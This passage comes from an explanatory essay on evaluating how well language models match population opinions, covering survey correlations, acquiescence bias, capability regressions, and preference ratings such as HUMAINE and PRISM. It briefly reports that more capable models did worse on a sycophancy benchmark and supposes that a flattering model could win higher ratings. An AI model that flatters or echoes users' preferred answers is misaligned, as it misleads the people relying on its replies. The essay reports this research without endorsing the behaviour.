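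The researchers then calculated each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale. For each pair of questions, they measured the correlation across the ten groups, which is high if the groups that score high on one question also score high on the other. This produced one table of correlations for people and one for each steering method. OpinionGPT's table had a correlation of 0.090 with the human table, and the prompted model's had 0.158. Two random halves of the human sample agreed at 0.999, so noise in the survey can't explain these low figures. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT's correlation fell to -0.018 and the prompted model's rose to 0.240.

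The method that fit single questions better was therefore worse at reproducing which opinions go together, although the sizes of its correlations were slightly closer to the human ones on individual questions. These results come from one small model and only ten groups. They also concern differences between group averages, so they don't show whether one simulated person's answers would fit together.

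*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* gets closer to that by treating each conversation as one respondent. A model answers the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, and correlations between its answers are computed across repeated conversations. The study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Mistral-7B gave its reasons before answering and sampling was on, its average squared difference from Americans' mean answers was 0.022, which is within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 found between Western countries.

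The distance between Mistral's table of correlations and the American one was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were. Llama 3 fit worse than Mistral on single questions (0.059) but better on correlations (1.29). Part of the gap between models and people may be sampling noise. If a model's correlations come from 50 conversations, for example, unrelated questions will typically show correlations of about 0.14, positive or negative, whereas the human samples had at least 1,200 respondents.

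An analyst estimating how many people would support both of two policies needs to know how people's answers to the two questions are related, but someone asking for advice on a single question may not.

### Measurement invariance

Survey researchers have long worried about whether a question measures the same thing in different groups. If it does, the question has measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the condition as

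F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the answer, ξ is the underlying trait that the question is meant to measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. In other words, once we know how strongly someone holds the underlying attitude, their group should tell us nothing more about how they will answer.

Suppose a questionnaire measures people's sense of family duty by asking whether adult children should take in a parent. People with a stronger sense of duty agree more often, both with this and with related statements. Researchers can check these relationships with factor analysis. If a model's answers depend mostly on the order of the options, the relationships will be different, and the model will still get a score that doesn't measure a sense of duty.

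A model that gives the same answer to every statement can still produce a human-looking average. Many questionnaires include reverse-keyed statements, which someone with the trait should disagree with. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and, after the researcher flips the scale, 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3. Sühr and colleagues cite a reference sample in which people's average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

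Reverse-keyed statements can also separate the two influences. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimate them from a respondent's average answer to ordinary statements (R_f) and to reversed ones before flipping (R_r), with m as the midpoint of the scale:

trait = m + ½ (R_f - R_r)

bias = ½ (R_f + R_r) - m

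If a model's agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 averages 4.2 for statements in favour of family duty and 3.4 for statements against it, its trait estimate is 3.4 and its bias towards agreeing is 0.8. A survey with only favourable statements would have given it a score of 4.2, overestimating its support for family duty by 0.8.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 56 post-trained models and nearly 21,000 people, using a 300-item personality questionnaire. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, depending on the trait, but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Among the open models, bias declined only weakly with size, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The ten commercial models had less bias than the open ones, but still more than people on most traits. These percentages may not apply to opinion questions. But many opinion surveys use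 the same agree-disagree format, and a model that tends to agree will seem to fit populations that agree with the survey's statements.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on models and develop new ones. For opinion surveys, this goes further than their argument requires. A total variation distance between a model's answers and Country B's correctly describes those answers even without measurement invariance. A researcher needs measurement invariance to infer that the model shares Country B's values, or will give advice that reflects them.

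If a question's content determines a strong model's answers and its format determines a weak model's, the two models' scores measure different things. A correlation between score and capability may then partly reflect this change in what the survey measures.

### What careful elicitation recovers

Researchers who still want to use surveys can reply that much of the noise comes from poor methods. Khan and colleagues themselves say their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. The simplest remedy is to average over many wordings of the prompt. If the effects of different wordings are independent, averaging over 30 of them reduces the noise by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, so a noise-to-signal ratio of 1.5 for one prompt would fall to about 0.27.

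Better prompting and sampling also help. When Mistral-7B gave its reasons but always produced its most likely text, its squared difference from Americans was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Sampling its answers reduced the model's difference to the 0.022 reported above. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* therefore recommends asking for reasons, sampling dozens of answers and using several measures. Khan and colleagues found that, with a standard prompt, steered models were 6.14 times as far from people as people from different countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.94 times, but a randomly chosen other country would still have been a better guide than the models.

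We can still be fairly confident that models lean towards self-expression values on this questionnaire in English, even though we can't say which of two neighbouring models leans more. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the cultural map were in its self-expression half, and their average position was only 0.39 units from where an earlier study had put OpenAI's models.

Repetition can't remove an effect that all the prompts share. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values, so an average over tones depends on how many prompts of each tone the researcher includes. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. When Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters, it shifted the ratings by up to 0.77 on a scale from -1 to 1, depending on the cultural trait. There may be no single correct method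 in such cases, but the most useful score comes from prompts that resemble how people will use the model. For an assistant, that usually means asking for a full reply with reasons.

### Checks for a survey score

Before treating a score as evidence of alignment with a population, we should ask for the following:

- The model fits the population better than random answers, a constant answer, the midpoint of the scale and the average of all populations do. If it doesn't, there is no evidence that it has captured anything specific to that population.
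- The result holds when the researcher shuffles the options and reverses the statements.
- Any difference between models or groups is larger than the variation across seeds and reasonable wordings. The researcher chose those wordings in advance and reports refusals separately.
- If the model is meant to simulate a population, the correlations between its answers resemble those in the human data, with two halves of the human sample as the benchmark.
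- The model's survey answers agree with what it writes when someone asks for advice. Moore, Deshpande and Yang, in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, include this comparison in their definition of consistency, along with agreement across paraphrases, related questions and languages.

Researchers who compare models of different capability need to run these checks on each model, because weak models are more likely to fail them.

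## How far general capability predicts fit with a population

A survey score that passes these checks may still mostly reflect general capability. To find out, researchers score many models on both fit and capability and measure how well capability predicts fit. Dai and colleagues did this for models serving a single user, and a few studies have now done it for populations.

### Regressing fit on capability

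The usual tool is a straight line:

A_i = a + b c_i + e_i

A_i is model i's fit with the population, c_i is its capability as one number (an index value or a first principal component), and e_i is the remainder, the part of the fit that the line misses. Researchers choose a and b to make the squared remainders as small as possible. The share of the variation in fit that capability explains is then

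r² = 1 - variance of e / variance of A

If r² is 1, anyone who knows a model's capability can work out its fit. If r² is 0, capability is no help.

In an invented example, the line fitted across many models is 0.50 + 0.002c for Country A and 0.57 + 0.001c for Country B, where c is a model's capability. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 0.80 for Country A and 0.72 for Country B, but it scores 0.85 and 0.70.

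| | Predicted fit | Actual fit | Remainder | Typical size of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.02 |
| Country B | 0.72 | 0.70 | -0.02 | 0.04 |

The remainder for Country A is 2.5 times the typical size, so something other than capability probably makes this model suit Country A. The remainder for Country B is unremarkable. The two scores differ by 0.15. We would expect a gap of 0.08 for any model this capable, and the other 0.07 is particular to this one.

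A steep slope b means that stronger models fit the population much better on average, but the explained share r² will still be low if models scatter widely around the line.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did a similar analysis of benchmarks meant to measure safety. They took the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance among chat models, and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

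These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that a judge model prefers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Decides alike for different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids US stereotypes | 0.29 |
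| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | -0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. ETHICS therefore measures capability as well as most capability tests do. However, more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

ETHICS mostly tests what a model knows, while the sycophancy benchmark tests how it behaves. If the same pattern holds for populations, capability should be a better predictor of how well a model can state a group's opinions than of the model's own default leanings. But Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring them, and none of their benchmarks compares a model with a defined population.

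The correlation with general capability also depends on the metric. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell unsafe records of AI agents' actions from harmless ones. Across 20 models, scores on a standard knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of record, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the harmless ones. When they had tested only nine models, the correlation for harmless records was 0.85.

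### Steered base models and the World Values Survey

The most direct evidence for populations comes from *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), which uses the World Values Survey in 17 countries and territories. Each prompt describes a person by region, sex, generation, education, social class, religiosity, and urban or rural residence, then asks a survey question. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the answers with the distribution of answers from at least 30 real respondents with that profile. The error, or loss, is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

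They first ran this test on 85 models with between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and trained on English web text from the same source. Training each model took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. Loss fell steadily as computation rose, and computation explained 85% of the variation in loss. This trend includes only the models with the best balance of size and training text at each level of computation, so it is based on far fewer than 85 models.

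The second test used 35 open base models from several developers, with up to 70 billion parameters. Ziems and colleagues measured capability by the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, which captured 62% of the variance. They then regressed loss on capability separately for each country. Capability explained 60% of the variation in loss for Canada, 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

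The kind of capability mattered too. For Canada, fit was most closely related to scores on two tests of common sense (correlations of 0.78 and 0.73, ignoring the sign) and least closely to programming (0.38). A model that scores higher on a capability index because it got better at programming may therefore not fit Canadians any better.

Ziems and colleagues suspected that the differences between countries came from training text. For each country, they counted mentions of ten large cities in a sample of one billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from the 85 models' training text. Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, Pakistani cities 3,627 times and Burmese cities 761 times. Capability predicted fit better for countries whose cities appeared more often (correlation 0.7, rank correlation 0.8).

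This explanation is sensible, but there is fairly little evidence for it. The published counts cover eight countries, and a correlation of 0.7 across eight points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94. South Korea's count is almost the same as Pakistan's, yet Pakistan has the weakest relationship of all 17. The counts are also only a proxy for the text that the 35 open models were trained on.

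Among the controlled models, computation explained 90% of the variation in loss for Myanmar, but among the open models, capability explained only 8%. These results are compatible because models from different developers also differ in which text they learned from. If a developer increases only the amount of training, the model learns more about everything in its text, including Myanmar. But a model trained on more Burmese news may fit Myanmar better than a stronger model from another developer. Capability is therefore a poor guide to which existing model fits Myanmar best, though this doesn't show that scale is useless for Myanmar.

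These results concern steered alignment, since the prompt names the region and six other traits. They also cover only base models, which Ziems and colleagues chose partly to avoid the loss of variety that comes with post-training. So we can't tell from them whether more capable assistants give advice that suits Canadians or Pakistanis when nobody mentions a country. The 35 models are also old, mostly from 2023 or 2024, and some are weak enough to have trouble with the format of a survey question, which could account for part of Canada's 60%.

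The study also covered laboratory experiments on learning and choice, and a long-running panel survey of Americans. More computation generally improved results on both, but about a third of the experiments seemed unlikely to improve with scale. The researchers fine-tuned models of different sizes on data from the experiments and retested them on five of the difficult ones. Larger models now had a clear advantage in only one of them, which Ziems and colleagues take as a sign that the problem there had been a mismatch between the models and the people in the experiment. The participants were psychology students in Arizona, so I would not rely on this result as evidence about Myanmar.

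### The estimate of 83 times more compute

The best open model had a loss of 0.48 for Myanmar and 0.23 for India. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a model that gives yes a probability of 24% has a loss of about 0.48, using natural logarithms.

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the loss for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times more compute. They calculate this as 10^(0.48/0.25), where 0.25 is the size of the slope for Myanmar in the controlled models. But their scaling law is

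log L = β log C + α

where L is loss and C is compute. With β = -0.25, multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^-0.25, which is never zero:

| Increase in compute | Loss for Myanmar |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| 83 times | 0.16 |
| 10,000 times | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.015 |

So 83 times more compute would remove about two-thirds of the loss. In the example, the model's figure for yes would rise from 24% to about 42%, but the right answer is 70%.

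The figure of 83 would be correct if the loss, and not its logarithm, fell by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. But then the loss would be negative at 100 times more compute. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the loss would have to stop falling linearly before it reached zero.

Sampling error also limits how low the loss can go. With 30 respondents and four options, a model that predicted the population's true shares exactly would still have an average loss of about 0.05, because the sample differs from the population by that much.

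The extrapolation is also long. Yi-1.5-34B, one of the 35 open models, took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train, by the usual approximation (six times the parameters times the training tokens). That is about 7,000 times more than the largest of the controlled models, and the estimate extends a further factor of 83 beyond it. Ziems and colleagues ask readers to treat such numbers as rough magnitudes, but "approaching zero" is the wrong magnitude under their own formula.

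### Slopes that differ by family and language

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, came closer to measuring default behaviour. They tested nine post-trained models: three sizes of Google's Gemma, three of AI2's OLMo-2, and three successive OpenAI models ending with GPT-4o. Writing in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese and naming no country, they asked each model to imagine surveying, say, ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies. Another model then labelled each invented reply as for or against.

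This gives the share of replies in favour for each topic. The fit score is the rank correlation between these shares and the real shares in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. If the topics have the same order of support among a model's simulated Danes as among real Danes, the score is 1, even if every simulated share is 20 points too high.

Rystrøm and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which allows for the fact that many of the scores come from the same model:

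fit = α_model + β₁ × consistency + β₂ × capability + error

In the regression, each model has its own starting level, α. The effect of consistency, β₁, can differ by language, and the effect of capability, β₂, can differ by both language and family. Capability means performance on multilingual benchmarks. Consistency is how closely a model's answers agree when it gets the same topic again, and the regression includes it because it can raise a fit score by itself.

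These are the slopes for capability, with an asterisk where p < 0.05:

| | Danish | Dutch | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive* | positive* | positive* | positive* |
| OLMo-2 | 0.44* | 0.29* | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI | 0.05 | 0.05 | -0.24* | -0.30* |

In some model families, models with better multilingual capability fit the population better, but OpenAI's fit worse in English and Portuguese as that capability improves. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold below which capability helps a model to follow the instructions at all, and above which the preferences of developers and annotators matter more. This is consistent with the table, but each family has three models, so each slope is essentially a line through three levels of capability, and the p-values are low partly because each model gave many answers.

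The coefficient for consistency ranged from 0.41 to 0.72 across the four languages and was highly significant in each. The sizes of the coefficients depend partly on the units of the two measures, so they don't show that consistency matters more than capability. But noise does have a large effect on the score, and some of that effect could have appeared as an effect of capability if the regression had left out consistency.

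Even the best scores were only around 0.7, while the values of most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 (on a slightly different measure). A model could therefore do about as well by answering for the wrong country. In English and Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American values than to those of the other countries that speak the language, but this was true of only one model in Danish and none in Dutch. This lean towards the United States didn't consistently shrink or grow with capability in any model family.

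### Scale and post-training

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets of human behaviour into one benchmark. Across 45 models, performance rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same amount, though Ziems and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing among the larger models. Good simulators also tended to do well on knowledge-intensive reasoning. Both results support the idea that predicting people is largely a capability. But even the best models had limited success, and they did worse when simulating specific demographic groups. *SimBench* also reports a trade-off between ordinary post-training and simulating diverse opinions.

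That trade-off can cancel the gains from scale. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered five survey questions as 256 invented Americans. On three of the questions, 97% to 100% of them chose the same option, although real Americans were much more divided. A lack of text about Americans can't explain this. Some of the uniformity comes from the method, because the researchers had the model always give its most likely answer. But that answer could still have varied from one invented person to another, and it mostly didn't.

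Training a model on surveys does not guarantee that it will reproduce the variation in a population's answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a version of Tulu 3 70B fine-tuned on the World Values Survey. On one question, neither model varied its answer within any of 12 countries, yet both were right 79% of the time, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have thought they were doing well.

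### Whether scale will be enough

This evidence can be read to suggest that scale will close most of the gaps. Fit improved with computation in the controlled models, even for Myanmar, and with model size in *SimBench*. Ziems and colleagues expect such fast progress for well-represented populations that simulating people in places like Canada and China will soon be cheaper and more reliable than surveying them.

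I think this goes too far. An explained share of 60% for Canada means that stronger models fit Canadians better than weaker ones do, which is compatible with all of them fitting badly. Recent models don't always beat much simpler methods either. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small with a baseline that predicts answers from how similar the questions are in meaning, and the language models did not always win. (The questions were in English and on a narrow subject.)

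The other reading is that some populations need dedicated work. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude this from their inconsistent slopes, and Ziems and colleagues partly agree about under-represented populations. For example, in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned an open model, which runs on a single graphics card, on over 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. On opinion surveys from the same families as its training data, the model predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, level with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On new questions, the Claude models were more accurate. Imam works for the company that built the model, so an independent test would be welcome, but the result is believable. The right data can make up for a great deal of scale on familiar questions, and less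 on unfamiliar ones.

How much scale helps depends on the kind of fit. For steered prediction of a population that has written a lot, scale will probably account for most of the improvement. Scale should help for Myanmar too, but if the power law holds, cutting the loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much compute, and a few good surveys would surely be cheaper. For default alignment, there is much less evidence, and it doesn't favour scale. The OpenAI models got better at languages while their fit in English and Portuguese fell.

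### What adjustment cannot do

A weak correlation between capability and fit may only mean that the fit scores are noisy. If a share R of the variation in fit scores is real and the rest is random error, then

observed r² = true r² × R

If capability explains 64% of the true differences in fit, a regression will show only 32% when half of the variation in scores is noise, and 6%, the figure for Pakistan, when nine-tenths is noise. Noise on that scale seems unlikely here, given how smoothly the controlled models improved on Myanmar, but many studies don't report enough to rule it out. Scores also depend on how researchers elicit the answers. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), changing the method often affected scores more than switching to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did.

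The share of variation in fit that capability explains also depends on which models are in the sample. The invented line for Country A has a slope of 0.002 and remainders of typical size 0.02. If the models' capabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points, capability explains 80% of the variation in fit. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, it explains only 8%, even though the slope and the typical size of the remainders are the same. An r² from models of very mixed ability is therefore no guide to choosing between this year's best models.

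Models from one developer share data and training methods, so they tend to fall on the same side of the line. If 35 models were independent, the 95% interval for Canada's explained share would run from about 35% to 78%, and Pakistan's would reach up to 29%. But if they come in seven families of five, and the remainders within a family correlate at 0.6, they carry about as much information as 10 independent models. Canada's interval then starts at 8% and Pakistan's reaches 58%. Comparing the two countries directly on the same models would be more precise than these intervals suggest, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Adding models from the same seven families would not narrow the intervals much.

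If capability causes fit, subtracting the fit that capability predicts removes a real improvement. A stronger model may give better answers because it knows more about family life in Country A. Suppose a developer replaces a model that has a capability of 110 and a fit of 0.74 with one that has a capability of 150 and a fit of 0.80. The line for Country A predicts fits of 0.72 and 0.80, so the remainder falls from +0.02 to 0, even though the new model fits people in Country A better.

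The regression can't distinguish this case from one in which capability and fit have a common cause. For example, a rich developer can afford both more computation and more text from Country A. The two scores would then rise together even if capability did nothing for fit, and a poorer developer who bought only more computation would not improve its model's fit. Controlled experiments like the one with 85 models can separate the two cases because the researchers decide what changes. Nobody appears to have run one on default alignment yet, which would require varying post-training as well as size.

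Someone choosing a model for Country A should compare only the raw scores, 0.74 and 0.80. The remainder is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the developer did anything for Country A beyond building a stronger model, but only as a reason to look more closely.

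## Separating overall quality from group preference in ratings

Researchers can show people answers from two models and ask which they prefer, instead of comparing a model's answers with a survey. This lets people judge full replies to their own questions. But an answer may win because nearly everyone would think it better or because it suits the group judging it, so a model's win rate reflects both its quality and the tastes of that group.

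### The Bradley-Terry model

Researchers usually turn such votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model i a score θ_i so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ_i - θ_j))

fits the votes as closely as possible. Reward models use the same formula, but they score single replies. If one model's score is 0.4 higher than another's, it should win 60% of their comparisons. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all of them would change nothing.

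This version assumes that every rater is equally likely to prefer i. To allow for groups, researchers can add an adjustment u for each model in each group g:

advantage of i over j in group g = (θ_i - θ_j) + (u_ig - u_jg)

The advantage then replaces θ_i - θ_j in the first formula. Raising a model's shared score by 1 and lowering all its adjustments by 1 leaves every prediction the same, so the data alone cannot determine either one. The usual solution is to make each model's adjustments average zero across the groups, so that its shared score is the average of its scores in each group, with every group counting equally.

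Suppose one model has a shared advantage of 0.4 over another, and the group adjustments change this by +0.6 for young people and -0.6 for old people. Without ties, the results are:

| Group | Advantage | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Old | 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2 | 45% |

If old people make up three quarters of the population, the average advantage is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × (-0.2) = 0.1. If they make up more than five sixths, the average is negative and the other model scores higher. The models and everyone's tastes are the same in both cases, so a model's "general" score depends on the makeup of the population.

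### HUMAINE

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied this approach on a large scale in an evaluation called HUMAINE. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style. Nobody told the models who they were talking to, so the votes reflect the models' default behaviour.

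The study sorted people by age, ethnicity and politics. Its statistical model gives each language model a shared score and an adjustment for each group on these three dimensions, and then weights the groups by their share of the census population. It also allows for ties:

P(i wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^-η + ν)

Here η is i's advantage and ν controls how common ties are. (This puts η on a different scale from the example above. Leaving ties aside, an advantage of 0.4 here means a win rate of 69%, not 60%.)

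Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. But the rankings differed between groups. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, had some of the largest differences:

| | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 55 and over |
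|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| United Kingdom | 2nd | 10th |

The fall from 1st among young Americans to 10th among older Britons reflects differences in both age and country. Between age groups within the same country, the drop is four places in one country and eight in the other. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many models below the top had scores too close to tell apart, so a slight change in score could move one of them several places. Noise would produce some movement on every dimension, so the finding that age matters more than politics or ethnicity is more convincing than the figure of 2.8.

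The study divided its participants into 22 overlapping groups with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons each. Its 28 models make 378 pairs, so each group averages only five to seven comparisons per pair. Petrova and colleagues therefore use partial pooling, which shrinks each group's adjustments towards zero, and shrinks them more when the group has little data. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing ideas, illustrates why this helps. Among men and among women, with samples in the thousands, the best and worst models' scores differed by about 0.5. Among non-binary people, with a sample of 128, one model scored about 0.85 and another about -0.85, probably because of noise.

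The formula also simplifies by adding the adjustments together. If older people and Conservatives both dislike a model, the formula assumes that older Conservatives dislike it by the sum of the two amounts. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at how often people declared ties. Combinations of traits accounted for 7% of the variation between groups for age and politics in the United States, but 50% for politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom. Some of the British groups were tiny, including one with 26 observations. How often people declare ties is also weak evidence of which models they prefer, because two groups can declare ties equally often and choose opposite winners.

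All three authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits study participants commercially and supplied the participants for this study. They conclude that developers should test models on carefully recruited samples, which would be good for Prolific's business. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and they have published the data for others to check.

### Average preference and capability

Even with the right population weights, the shared score measures average preference, and an answer can be popular for reasons largely unrelated to capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in HUMAINE when it was 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks. xAI's Grok 3 ranked 2nd for task performance and reasoning but 8th for communication style, and the overall vote combines both.

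The two are still related, as Ren and colleagues found for users' votes on Chatbot Arena, presumably because people dislike wrong answers when they notice them. But treating θ as capability and the group adjustments as alignment counts every preference the groups share as capability. If old and young people equally liked flattery, a flattering model would get a higher θ and no group adjustment for its flattery.

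Comparing pairs of models also can't show whether all of them serve a group badly. If every model gave older people worse answers by the same amount, the models' win rates would stay the same. Older participants in HUMAINE declared more ties (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest), but this could mean they found the models equally good, equally bad or hard to tell apart.

Ratings on a fixed scale can show that a group is dissatisfied with responses in general. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), people aged 51 to 60 found responses 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did, after controlling for country, gender, politics and ethnicity. If this refers to the odds of a higher rating, as is usual for this kind of regression, a 50% chance of a higher rating would fall to 37%. But older people may be stricter raters. Asking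 people to choose between two answers removes the effect of strictness, but it also removes any evidence that a whole group is dissatisfied.

### Differential item functioning

Test designers have a similar problem. *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of native English speakers and English learners taking the same mathematics test. The learners do worse on a long word problem, perhaps because they know less mathematics or because they misread the question. A question has differential item functioning, or fails measurement invariance, if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

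The simplest model in item response theory, the statistical theory behind such tests, is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^-(θ - b))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the rival, so θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Suppose a native speaker and a learner both have an ability of 1, and the word problem has a difficulty of 0 for native speakers and 1 for learners. The native speaker has a 73% chance of getting it right, and the learner has 50%. Because their abilities are equal, the gap must come from the question.

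If every question were harder for learners by 1, their answers would look the same as if they were less able by 1. Similarly, votes alone can't determine how to split a model's score into shared and group parts. To separate difficulty from ability, test designers need a common measure of ability, which they often get from anchor questions that they assume are equally hard for both groups.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for differential item functioning in translated benchmarks, with about a hundred language models as the test-takers and versions of the same test in different languages as the groups. They call equal ability "ill-defined" in this setting because language affects how well models perform. A model may reason worse in Swahili than in English, so using the same model in both languages doesn't guarantee equal ability.

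They solved this by using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages as anchors. They then tested whether each of the other questions was harder or easier than in English, relative to the anchors. The share of questions that differed was 48.3% in a mathematics benchmark, averaged over ten languages, and 31.8% in a general knowledge benchmark, averaged over six. Swahili had the highest share on the knowledge benchmark, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics, at 63%. On the knowledge benchmark, affected questions were most common in science and technology and least common in the humanities, so cultural content can't be the whole explanation.

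All of the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may handle translation better. The anchors also limit what the method can detect. If translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, Dhar and colleagues would find a lower ability in Swahili but no differential item functioning, because their test detects only effects of language that differ between questions.

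For ratings, the equivalent of ability is a model's quality, and the question is whether old and young people respond differently to models of equal quality. A common measure is even harder to find here because, while a mathematics question has a right answer in any language, HUMAINE's shared score comes from the same votes whose group differences it is supposed to explain. An independent measure, such as the number of factual errors, would help only if the groups cared about errors equally, and assuming that they do is a claim about their values.

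### PRISM and its successors

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings to their backgrounds, which made it possible to study how preferences differ between groups. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, the participant's first message went to up to four models, and the participant rated each reply from 1 to 100.

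In the survey, most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). People may therefore share some standards of quality, and factual errors may be the best available anchor for comparing groups. However, these stated preferences were only weakly related to the reasons people gave for choosing particular replies.

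Rankings in PRISM also varied by group. Llama-7B was seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7B was seven places higher in Africa. But the rankings depended on the topic too. Zephyr-7B did well when people discussed something controversial and worse when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Different groups also chose somewhat different topics. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel.

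Kirk and colleagues point out that groups can appear to have different preferences only because they ask about different topics. Suppose a model wins 73% of comparisons about programming and 45% of those about health, regardless of who is judging. If 80% of young people's questions and 20% of old people's are about programming, and the rest are about health, the model wins 67% of comparisons among the young and 51% among the old. The gap comes entirely from what they asked. Kirk and colleagues partly dealt with this by balancing the types of conversation. They also found small sets of people who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

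The choice of raters affects who benefits. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing a model for the United States using ratings from 100 people. Compared with a representative sample, using only white raters left non-white people worse off, though it slightly helped the population as a whole. No model was the favourite of most people. People chose the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

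PRISM's raters are all English speakers recruited through Prolific, and most prompts have only one rater. Its largest successor is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so differences in topic can't explain why their ratings of those answers differ.

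Zhang and colleagues also found that ratings can hide disagreement when the answers are too similar. If both models tell the woman with the job offer to take it, a rater who thinks she should stay with her father can't show that by choosing between them. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time from a single model, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. The share rose to 60% when they asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", so the models could evidently write traditional answers but seldom did by default. Old and young people who give two models the same win rates may therefore still want different answers, which neither model gave.

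### Different values, different tasks or worse service

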